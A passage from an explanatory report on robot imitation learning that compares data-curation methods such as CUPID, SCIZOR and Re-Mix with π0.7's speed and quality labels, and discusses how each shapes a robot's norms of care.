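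where $T$ is the number of steps in an episode. A demonstration scores well if it made the actions in successful attempts more likely, and badly if it did the same for failed ones. CUPID can therefore learn something even when every attempt fails.

The software filters a dataset by removing the demonstrations with the lowest scores, and selects from a new batch by adding those with the highest. It scores each demonstration separately, so it may keep redundant ones. The developer has to decide how many to keep. Scoring a full dataset takes about as much computation as training the policy.

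### What CUPID changed

The simulated tests used three RoboMimic tasks with 300 demonstrations each, recorded by operators of varying skill. About 15% of the data was enough for the best result when the robot had to lift a cube. When it had to fit a square nut over a peg, removing almost any demonstration lowered the success rate. Curation helped most on a difficult task in which two arms had to coordinate. There, Agia and colleagues combined the influence score with one that penalizes erratic demonstrations. Their policy used fewer than a third of the demonstrations and succeeded more often than the standard diffusion policy.

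The CUPID experiments also included three tasks on a real robot arm, with 25 attempts per policy. In a rope-tying task with demonstrations of mixed quality, CUPID improved the success rate by 38% on average.

The other two tasks are more relevant to norms. In one, the robot had to tuck a bin under a shelf. Operators slid the bin into place in 80 demonstrations, and in another 40 they first picked it up and repositioned it. The researchers then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The policy trained on the original data always slid the bin and always failed. After curation, the policy picked the bin up more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts.

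In the remaining task, the robot had to take a book off a shelf, sometimes with another book lying on top. Pulling the lower book straight out made the upper one fall. Most demonstrations with a white background showed a book standing alone, so the policy often pulled the book straight out when the background was white, an example of causal confusion. CUPID removed many of the demonstrations that caused this behavior, and the success rate rose from 44% to 84%.

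These results show that filtering can change how a robot does a task as well as how often it succeeds. But in both cases the robot changed its method because the old one caused failures. With the original bin, sliding would presumably have worked, so filtering by success would not have discouraged it. In the book task, filtering encouraged care because the researchers counted a fallen book as a failure.

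### Good examples as the standard

Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, let the developer set the standard with a small validation set of good demonstrations. A training example scores well if learning from it would also help the policy predict what happens in the validation set. For each recorded step, the software computes

$$\text{score}(s,a) = \max_{(s',a')\in V} g(s',a')^\top g(s,a)$$

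where $V$ is the validation set and $g$ is the direction in which training on a step would move the network, scaled to length 1. The score therefore measures how closely the directions for two steps agree.

Taking the maximum is the main change from earlier influence methods, which sum or average over all validation steps. Suppose a recorded grasp has a similarity of 0.8 to one validation step and 0 to nine others. Its average is only 0.08, so it looks nearly useless even though it closely matches the one step that shows a grasp.

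The software then averages the step scores within each demonstration and keeps or removes the whole demonstration. When Lee and colleagues selected individual steps instead, they got too many grasping moments and too few reaching movements.

The simulation experiment began with 100 successful and 100 failed attempts at moving a can, and used 10 successful ones as the validation set. A policy trained on the selected half succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best rival selection method. On a real robot that had to grasp a banana, the success rates were 86.7% and 56.7%.

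In both experiments, the filter mainly had to separate successes from failures, which a simple success label would also have done. A third experiment had no failed demonstrations. The robot had to move a banana, but the training data showed only a peach, a mango, a snack and gum. A policy trained on the best-scoring 40 of the 80 demonstrations succeeded in 93.3% of attempts, more often than one trained on all 80.

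A developer could in principle fill the validation set with gentle demonstrations. The filter would then favor training data that teaches similar movements, without anyone writing a formula for gentleness. Lee and colleagues did not try this. The demonstrations would also share other traits, such as a particular operator's pace, and the filter could favor those too.

### Progress, predictability and dataset weights

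*SCIZOR* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) filters demonstrations without rollouts or examples of good behavior. It removes steps in which the robot makes little progress and steps that nearly duplicate others. To measure progress, a network takes the first and last images of a two-second clip and estimates how many seconds of normal progress lie between them. A clip with only half a second's worth of progress gets a penalty of 1.5. Each step's final score also includes the episode's average, so a slow operator loses more data throughout.

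On a set of real-robot tasks, SCIZOR deleted 7.9% of the data, and the success rate rose by 32.9 percentage points. The largest categories of data flagged by its progress filter were slow motion, failed manipulation and pauses. The researchers acknowledge that the method assumes steady progress and handles waiting or repeated stirring poorly. Like the stalling measure described earlier, it could therefore penalize cautious waiting. The filter catches some collisions, but only if they delay the task.

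Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, keep demonstrations whose actions are varied but predictable from the situation. They measure this by the mutual information between situations $S$ and actions $A$:

$$I(S;A) = \mathcal{H}(A) - \mathcal{H}(A\mid S)$$

The first entropy is high when the robot does many different things during a task, and the second is low when an observer could predict the robot's next action from the situation. On RoboMimic's can task, filtering this way improved the success rate by over 10% compared with using all the data.

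This score can penalize demonstrations in which the operator felt something the policy can't sense. If $Z$ is that hidden information, then $\mathcal{H}(A\mid S) \ge I(A;Z\mid S)$. For example, when an operator loosens the grip in response to pressure that the cameras don't show, the action looks unpredictable, and the demonstration may score lower than one in which the operator always squeezes equally hard. Pauses are easy to predict, so the method can also favor the same pauses that SCIZOR removes. Hejna and colleagues recommend filtering pauses out separately.

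*DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each part of a large dataset helps a policy on a particular target task. The paper describes success as the ideal measure, but to avoid running the robot, it uses the policy's prediction error on a few held-out demonstrations of that task. In one simulated task, a policy trained on the top 10% of the data succeeded seven times as often as one trained on everything. The full set included low-quality exploration by a reinforcement-learning agent, so there was a lot of bad data to remove. Calculating the scores takes several times as much computation as training on all the data.

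*Re-Mix* (Hejna, Bhateja et al., 2024) assigns weights to whole datasets within Open X-Embodiment. It trains a reference policy and then a second policy, giving more weight to datasets where the second still predicts actions worse than the reference. It aims for a policy that does reasonably well on every dataset. In real-robot tests, policies trained with these weights did 38% better on average than with weights based on dataset size, and 32% better than with weights chosen by experts. *ProMix* (2026) achieves a statistically comparable success rate and uses less compute to find the weights.

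Dataset weights can also change norms unintentionally. Re-Mix raised one dataset, Toto, from 3.4% of the training mixture to 16.3%, possibly because its actions had an unusual distribution. This gave the Toto operators' habits almost five times as much weight, for reasons unrelated to how carefully they worked.

### A gentle demonstration and a rough one

A filter can favor one style of demonstration over another. In an invented example, two operators each put a sturdy glass on a shelf without breaking it. One works slowly and grips with 6 newtons, while the other works fast and grips with 18. A policy trained on many demonstrations of both kinds then makes 100 attempts, 50 in each style. The robot succeeds in 40 of the gentle attempts and fails in 10, mostly because it runs out of time. It succeeds in 45 of the rough attempts and fails in 5.

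With returns of 1 and −1, the gentle attempts average 0.6 and the rough ones 0.8. Suppose that extra weight on a demonstration has an influence of +0.5 on attempts in its own style and −0.5 on attempts in the other. In a simplified version of CUPID's score, the two demonstrations receive

$$\Psi_{\text{gentle}} = \tfrac12(0.5\times0.6 - 0.5\times0.8) = -0.05, \qquad \Psi_{\text{rough}} = +0.05$$

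The filter removes the gentle demonstration first. If both styles always succeeded, both would score zero, and the filter could not rank one above the other.

Now suppose the developer subtracts 0.05 from the return for every newton above 10. The rough attempts lose 0.4, which lowers their average return to 0.4, while the gentle ones still average 0.6. The scores become +0.05 for the gentle demonstration and −0.05 for the rough one. Any penalty above 0.025 per newton reverses the order, so the developer has to decide how many more failures to accept for a gentler grip.

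CUPID's formula allows a return with a force penalty, because $R(\tau)$ can be any number. Agia and colleagues found that the method also worked with a return of 0 for failures, but they did not test a force penalty. The robot would need to measure force only during its own attempts, so a developer could try this with a dataset like DROID, which has no field for contact force.

The table lists what each method favors. The last column is inferred from how the score works, since none of the studies tested this case.

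| Method | What the score favors | Likely effect on a slow, gentle demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| CUPID | Success of the trained policy | Keeps it if attempts in that style succeed more often |
| Quality over Quantity | Resemblance to chosen examples | Keeps it if the examples are slow and gentle |
| SCIZOR | Steady progress and little repetition | Removes the slowest parts |
| Mutual information | Varied but predictable actions | Keeps it if the policy can see why the operator slows down |
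| DataMIL | Accurate prediction of a target task | Keeps it if the target demonstrations are similar |
| Re-Mix | Good prediction across all datasets | Depends on the dataset it belongs to |

### Filters for care, risk and preference

None of these six methods was tested as a way to make robots gentler or safer. The clearest experiment with that aim is the one described earlier, in which Balaji and colleagues' damage filter made policies substantially safer in simulation.

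*DiscoDemo* (2026) also filters for safety, but its demonstrations come from a reinforcement-learning program instead of teleoperators. The filter rejects demonstrations with unintended contact or too much movement of nearby objects. Without further changes to the program, only 31% of successful demonstrations passed on one task and 24% on another. The filter made the demonstrations safer, but *DiscoDemo* measured safety only in the demonstrations, not in the policies trained on them.

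Removing bad examples does not guarantee that a policy will avoid the behavior they show. The imitation baseline in *SafeDojo* learned only from collision-free demonstrations but still had collisions.

No study covered here filtered manipulation demonstrations by how people near the robot would prefer it to move. Hejna and colleagues' paper on mutual information cites an earlier method that learns from human quality labels, but a skillful demonstration can still make a bystander uncomfortable. Tesla's use of human graders to select clips is closer to a preference filter, but Tesla has published no comparison with training on unfiltered clips.

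Filtering therefore has some promise as a way to align robot policies. It changed the policy's method in the bin task, and the damage filter made policies safer. Side effects are harder to judge because most of these studies measured only success. For example, SCIZOR removes many slow movements, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the resulting policies handled objects more roughly. There is also little evidence about how filtered policies behave in new situations. The curated bin policy coped with a changed weight distribution, but CUPID had chosen its data using failed attempts with that same change.

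### Whether discarding data hurts generalization

The main objection to filtering is that a robot needs varied experience, and even a clumsy demonstration can show it an unfamiliar position or object. Several results support this objection. In the square-nut task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues found that a policy for putting a pen in a cup did slightly better when trained on all the data than when trained on the best-scoring half, even though operators had deliberately made mistakes in half of the original demonstrations. Keeping only the fastest quarter of the cup-stacking episodes also caused many more failures.

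Comparing filtered data with a random subset of the same size helps separate the effect of having less data from the effect of which demonstrations remain. On the pen task, the policy trained on the filtered half did much better than one trained on a random half, so the filter had chosen well, but the policy still needed more examples. SCIZOR beat random deletion of the same amount of data by 16.1% on average.

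A policy already pretrained on large, varied datasets may be able to learn a task from a small, clean one. Agia and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning π0 on data that CUPID had selected for a smaller policy. On both the rope and bin tasks, π0 did significantly better with the curated data than with the original set, so pretraining had not taught it to ignore poor demonstrations. In the banana-grasping experiment, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned NVIDIA's GR00T N1 on only 60 selected demonstrations. They found that keeping too few demonstrations reduced the variety of situations covered, and they recommend trying subsets of several sizes.

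Filtering can preserve generalization in pretraining too. When Re-Mix cut its selection from Open X-Embodiment to 25% of the original size, the success rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points on tests that included unfamiliar objects and starting positions. The smaller set still held tens of thousands of demonstrations from several robots, so this result does not show that a few hundred careful episodes would be enough to train a general-purpose policy.

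The reply therefore applies best to fine-tuning on a specific task. The objection is strongest when data are scarce or the filter removes rare situations, and for care, these may be the important ones. If only ten episodes show an operator working around a child's hand, and eight of them are clumsy, a strict quality filter leaves only two examples of that situation.

Correcting a demonstration can avoid the loss of training data that comes with removing it. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) looked for episodes whose written instruction did not match what the robot did. Removing them raised the average success rate on a real robot from 73.8% to 78.8%, but the policy succeeded at placing objects only 40% of the time, probably because it had fewer movements to learn from. Keeping the episodes and correcting their instructions raised the average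 success rate to 90.0%.

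## Labeling demonstrations by speed and quality instead of discarding them

A developer can keep slow or clumsy episodes in the training set by labeling them as such. During training, the policy receives the label along with the instruction, and at run time an engineer sets the label to the speed and quality they want. Physical Intelligence built π0.7 around this idea.

### The labels in π0.7

Ai and colleagues call these labels episode metadata. The first is the episode's length in time steps, rounded to the nearest 500. The second is a quality score from 1 to 5, with 5 the best. The third marks whether the robot made a mistake in a given part of the episode, such as missing a grasp or doing the wrong subtask. People assign the scores and mark the mistakes.

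The labels enter the prompt as ordinary text, after the camera images. The table lists the parts of the paper's example, in which a robot peels vegetables. The last row shows whether the robot's commands move its joints or position its hand.

| Part of the prompt | Example | Source in training | Setting at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Peel vegetables | Human annotator | The user's request |
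| Subtask | Pick up the peeler | Human annotator | A second network or a human supervisor |
| Speed | 8000 | Length of the episode | 15th percentile of the task's episode lengths |
| Quality | 5 | Human score | Always 5 |
| Mistake | False | Human mark | Always false |
| Control mode | Joint | Type of command | Chosen for the task |

The speed label records duration in steps, so both a longer route and slower movement raise it. 8,000 steps take 2 minutes and 40 seconds on a robot that runs at 50 steps a second, but 6 minutes and 40 seconds on the heavier UR5e arms in the same paper, which run at 20. The intervals are also coarse for short tasks. At 50 steps a second, attempts lasting 16 and 24 seconds both get the label 1,000, although the second takes 50% longer.

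During training, the software leaves out all the metadata in 15% of examples and drops each label 5% of the time in the rest. All three labels therefore appear in about 73% of examples, and the policy also learns to act without them.

The training method is still behavior cloning, but the policy now predicts the demonstrator's actions from the labels as well as the images and the instruction. In the earlier example, a perfectly fitted policy reproduced its operators' mix of 70% slow and 30% fast approaches. If a label separates the two groups, the policy can learn each pace, and requesting the short duration produces the fast approach. The slow episodes still help the network learn what the objects look like and where to grasp them.

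### Explicit settings at run time

Some of the robot's norms become explicit in the run-time settings. By setting the length at the 15th percentile, the engineers request a duration shorter than about 85% of the recorded episodes for that task. They could request the median instead without retraining. A reviewer could also read this number, which wouldn't be possible if the policy had absorbed its pace from unlabeled recordings.

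The engineers can also make the labels count for more than they would in an ordinary request. At each step of turning noise into movement, the policy calculates one direction with the metadata and one without. The software then moves further in the direction that the metadata favors:

$$\nabla_a \log \pi_\theta(a\mid o,C) + \beta\left[\nabla_a \log \pi_\theta(a\mid o,C) - \nabla_a \log \pi_\theta(a\mid o,C^{\text{uncond}})\right]$$

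Here $a$ is the chunk of actions, $o$ the observations, $C$ the full prompt and $C^{\text{uncond}}$ the prompt without the metadata. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the push; Ai and colleagues use 1.3, 1.7 or 2.2. This technique, called classifier-free guidance, comes from image generation.

By Bayes' rule, the difference in brackets equals $\nabla_a \log p(m\mid a,o)$, where $m$ stands for the requested labels, so it points towards actions that make those labels more likely. Suppose annotators rated 80% of the fast approaches and 20% of the slow ones as quality 5. A plain request for quality 5 would then produce fast approaches 63% of the time. The share would rise to roughly 91% with $\beta = 1.3$ and 97% with $\beta = 2.2$.

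Guidance therefore exaggerates whatever tends to accompany a high score, even if the annotators were scoring something else. If they gave high marks for tidy folding, but the people who folded tidily also worked fast and gripped hard, guidance can make the robot work faster and grip harder too. The link between speed and quality, at least, is real, since Ai and colleagues note that shorter episodes often have higher quality, for instance because they contain fewer mistakes.

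### What counts as quality

The paper and its appendices do not include the annotators' instructions for scoring quality, so an outsider can't tell whether a rough but successful episode deserves a 5 or a 3. An appendix explains how the researchers scored the robot's test runs on 26 tasks, but only three have a criterion about care. The robot earns a point for driving through a door without bumping the doorway and another for returning a knife safely to its place. In the third task, it must fold a box without major damage. None of the criteria mentions contact force or people nearby.

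The metadata labels don't cover these either. Ai and colleagues write that the metadata "may contain various labels", but they list only length, quality and mistakes. An annotator could lower the quality score for rough handling or mark a dropped glass as a mistake. But a hard grip is difficult to see on video, and an annotator looking for failed grasps might not mark a near miss with someone's hand.

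Labels therefore move part of the value specification from the operators to the annotators. The operators' habits still determine which movements are available to the robot, but when an engineer asks for quality 5, the robot uses the ones that meet the annotators' standard for that score.

### Whether labels make mixed data useful

Ai and colleagues tested the labels on folding T-shirts and shorts. They rated the human operators' recordings by speed and fold quality, then formed four training sets from the top 30%, top 50%, top 80% and all of the data. They trained two models from scratch on each set, one with metadata and one without.

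The models with metadata kept improving as the training set grew, even though the average quality of the recordings fell. Without metadata, adding the weaker recordings could make the model worse. Labeling avoids the main objection to filtering, that it throws away useful experience, because the model can learn from every recording while an engineer can still ask it to perform the task as it was done in the best ones.

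The experiment covers only one kind of task, and its ranking combined speed with the result of the fold. An operator who folded slowly to avoid straining the seams would have ranked lower for it. The improvement therefore shows that labels help a model fold clothes well and fast, but not how gently the robot handled the clothes.

A second comparison covered the two laundry tasks, making espresso and building boxes. The full π0.7 did better than a version without metadata on all four, and the gap was largest in successes per hour. One would expect this if the labels mainly let engineers ask for speed. But that version lacked all three labels, so the comparison can't show how much each one contributed. It also doesn't show how closely the robot follows a requested duration. Jing and colleagues measured this for TempoVLA, which followed moderate speed commands closely but fell short of large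 ones.

Keeping varied data also helped π0.7 with unfamiliar tasks, such as spinning a desk fan. It did much worse on them when the researchers removed the 20% of the robot data with the greatest variety of tasks than when they removed a random 20%. This supports keeping unusual episodes, though it doesn't show that clumsy ones are as valuable as skilled ones.

### A smaller effect in an independent test

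*What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (Yan, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared labeling with filtering and weighting on the same data. The researchers used 5,000 simulated demonstrations by human teleoperators. Software calculated how much of each episode brought the robot closer to its goal, then sorted the episodes into five equal groups. Following π0.7, the researchers added the group number to the instruction as a quality tag. They pretrained three VLAs this way, fine-tuned them on 354 demonstrations of 24 new tasks and requested quality 5 at run time.

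Average success rose from 57.4% to 58.0% for π0.5, from 25.8% to 27.8% for X-VLA and from 5.1% to 8.8% for the small SmolVLA. When Yan and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds, the tags beat plain behavior cloning in six of nine comparisons, tied in one and did worse in two. No method was best for every model, and X-VLA did better with filtering than with tags in all four matched comparisons. On a real robot, the policy with tags succeeded in 78 of 240 attempts and the plain one in 76.

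Asking for quality 5 did not always help. After fine-tuning with tags, X-VLA succeeded more often in all three training runs when the researchers left the tag out at run time. Labels can therefore improve what a model learns without giving the developer a reliable way to control its behavior.

The difference from the π0.7 results may come partly from the fine-tuning. After pretraining, Yan and colleagues fine-tuned each model on new demonstrations that all had the same tag, so the last data the model learned from contained no contrast between good and bad. Ai and colleagues ran π0.7 without task-specific training. Customers who fine-tune a model on their own recordings are closer to Yan and colleagues' setup, so the labels in the pretraining data may matter less for them than their own operators' habits.

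The quality score in this test also shows how a label can penalize care. The score measures progress towards the goal, and Yan and colleagues warn that it may undervalue preparation or recovery that brings little immediate progress. Cautious waiting would also lower it. The researchers note that such labels don't explicitly encode safety either.

### Instructions that overcome habits

Instructions, like labels, can steer a policy away from what its demonstrators usually did. Ai and colleagues tested this with two reversed tasks. In their data, operators clearing a table always put trash in the trash can and dishes in a bin for washing. The researchers asked the robot to do the opposite with 12 objects. They also asked it to move food from a microwave to a fridge, though they had only collected data for moving food from the fridge to the microwave.

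Earlier models in the series struggled with both requests and often followed the pattern in the data. π0.7 did significantly better, but for the microwave task it needed a separate image model that generates a picture of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. That model was trained on web images and videos as well as robot recordings, so π0.7 overcame the habit partly with data from outside the demonstrations.

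These tests concern where objects go, and an instruction to be gentle might not work as well. *SafeStage* found that explicit warnings about a hazard reduced safe successes for other policies. Following instructions closely also removes some protection against bad instructions. A policy that sticks to its habit when told to put plates in the trash can is unhelpful, but it doesn't throw the plates away.

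A policy can also depart from its operators' habits without being prompted to. In Ai and colleagues' work, operators folding shirts on a light two-armed robot often tilted the gripper to hold the cloth against the table before lifting it. The researchers then ran π0.7 on the heavier UR5e arms, for which they had no laundry demonstrations. The policy approached the cloth vertically instead, which suits those arms better. It succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 80.6% for ten expert operators trying the task on that robot for the first time.

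This is impressive as a skill, but it means a norm demonstrated on one robot may not carry over to another. If the tilted approach had been the gentler one, a developer who checked only the original robot would not have noticed that the new robot no longer used it.

### Learning from earlier policies

Because π0.7's labels can mark an episode as poor, its developers could train it on recordings they would otherwise have left out. These include failed demonstrations and earlier models' test runs. People stepped in to correct the robot during some of those runs. The recordings also include attempts by π∗0.6 during its reinforcement learning, so π0.7 could copy what that model had learned through practice.

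When the researchers left out the recordings of earlier models' test runs, performance fell on all four laundry, espresso and box tasks, again most clearly in successes per hour. With these recordings, π0.7 matched the separate π∗0.6 models trained for each task and was faster at building boxes and folding the hardest laundry items, according to Ai and colleagues. Some of π0.7's speed therefore comes from π∗0.6, whose reward subtracted a point for every time step, rather than from any teleoperator's habits.

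This can shift the norm even if the run-time settings stay the same. Suppose the durations of 1,000 human demonstrations are spread evenly between 60 and 100 seconds, and those of 500 attempts by a reinforcement-trained policy are spread evenly between 40 and 60 seconds. The 15th percentile of the human episodes is 66 seconds. If the engineers take the percentile over all the episodes, it falls to 49 seconds, faster than any of the human demonstrations. If the next model also trains on attempts made at that pace, the same setting could speed it up again.

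People still influence the result, but increasingly by judging the robot's attempts. They decide whether each attempt succeeded, score its quality and mark its mistakes. This makes the process more like the human feedback used to train chat models, although here people score recorded episodes instead of choosing between two answers.

Recordings of this kind are also available outside Physical Intelligence. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026) describes a public dataset in which 3,118 of 3,718 episodes, or 84%, come from trained policies. Each episode is labeled with its result and the type of policy that produced it. Of the policies' attempts, 724 succeeded, 106 were suboptimal and 2,288 failed. All 600 human demonstrations are labeled successful, so the labels do not distinguish a careful demonstrator from a careless one.

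### Labels at other labs

NVIDIA uses software to label the recordings behind its GR00T robot models. *FLORA* (Leng, Man and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that labels each half-second of video as normal, suboptimal or failure. The definition of failure includes "an unsafe or destructive event", so the labels explicitly cover safety, which π0.7's do not. But the same category covers any major failure of the task, so a developer who asked a policy to avoid it could not tell the policy to accept more failed folds in exchange for fewer broken glasses.

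The labels are also unreliable for rare events. On 40 test episodes, the system found 53.3% of the failed half-seconds and wrongly marked about 11% of the normal ones as failures. If 1% of a dataset were failures and the rest were normal, fewer than 5% of the flagged half-seconds would be real failures. Even so, the general-purpose models in the comparison found at most 11.7% of the failures, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found none.

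The system is still attractive because of its low cost. Leng and colleagues estimate that labeling an hour of video costs 72 cents, and the system has labeled up to 200,000 hours in a day. Users can also write a scoring guide for a particular task, which the software applies to each recording. A developer could use this to score how gently a robot sets down a glass, as far as the cameras show it. NVIDIA describes using the labels to filter data, supply rewards and monitor robots, whereas Physical Intelligence puts labels in the policy's prompt.

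In *Robo-ValueRL* (2026), a trained network estimates how good each action is, and the software turns that estimate into text in the policy's prompt. The standard of quality therefore depends on what the network learned to rate highly. This is similar to the good and bad tags in π∗0.6.

By early December 2026, Physical Intelligence had not named a successor to π0.7, including when it opened its fine-tuning service in October. Early users of the service include a company that runs a wheel loader with nobody in the cab. A norm learned from household robots could cause considerable damage if the loader followed it.

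### What labels cannot select

An engineer can request only what someone has labeled. π0.7 has no setting for a lighter grip or more distance from people, and requesting quality 5 affects grip and distance only if they happened to influence the annotators' ratings. The length label applies to a whole episode, so an engineer can ask for a slower robot, but not for one that moves fast across an empty table and slows down beside a hand.

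Adding a label for force would help only if the recordings included the right forces. If every operator had squeezed the light bulb as hard as those without haptic feedback did on average, a user could request a gentle grip, but the policy would never have learned one. Operators with feedback did demonstrate gentle grips, but only on the bulb, so the policy might not grip other fragile objects gently when given the label "gentle".

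A policy may also fail to follow a quality label in a scene where that label never appeared in training. For example, annotators might score every episode at a cluttered sink as a 2 for quality because the work there was difficult and clumsy. If an engineer requests quality 5 at such a sink at run time, the policy may apply the careful style it learned elsewhere, or it may repeat the clumsy movements it learned at the sink. Labeling is still better than filtering here, because filtering would have left the policy with no examples of the cluttered sink.

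The careless episodes also remain part of what the model can do. Someone with access to the prompt could set quality to 1 and the mistake label to true, which is a valid prompt. If a software fault removed the metadata, the policy would fall back on what it learned from the 15% of training examples that were unlabeled, which mix good and bad behavior. Ai and colleagues always requested the highest quality and no mistakes, so their experiments don't show what π0.7 does in either case.

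Filtering gives no guarantee either, as the collisions in *SafeDojo* showed. But a developer doesn't have to treat all bad episodes the same way. A missed grasp followed by a second try is worth keeping with a label, since it can teach the robot to recover. An episode where the arm swings a knife past someone's face could teach a movement that nobody should be able to request, so the developer could delete it. The developer would first have to find such episodes, and neither a quality score nor a mark for mistakes distinguishes them from episodes of badly folded shirts.
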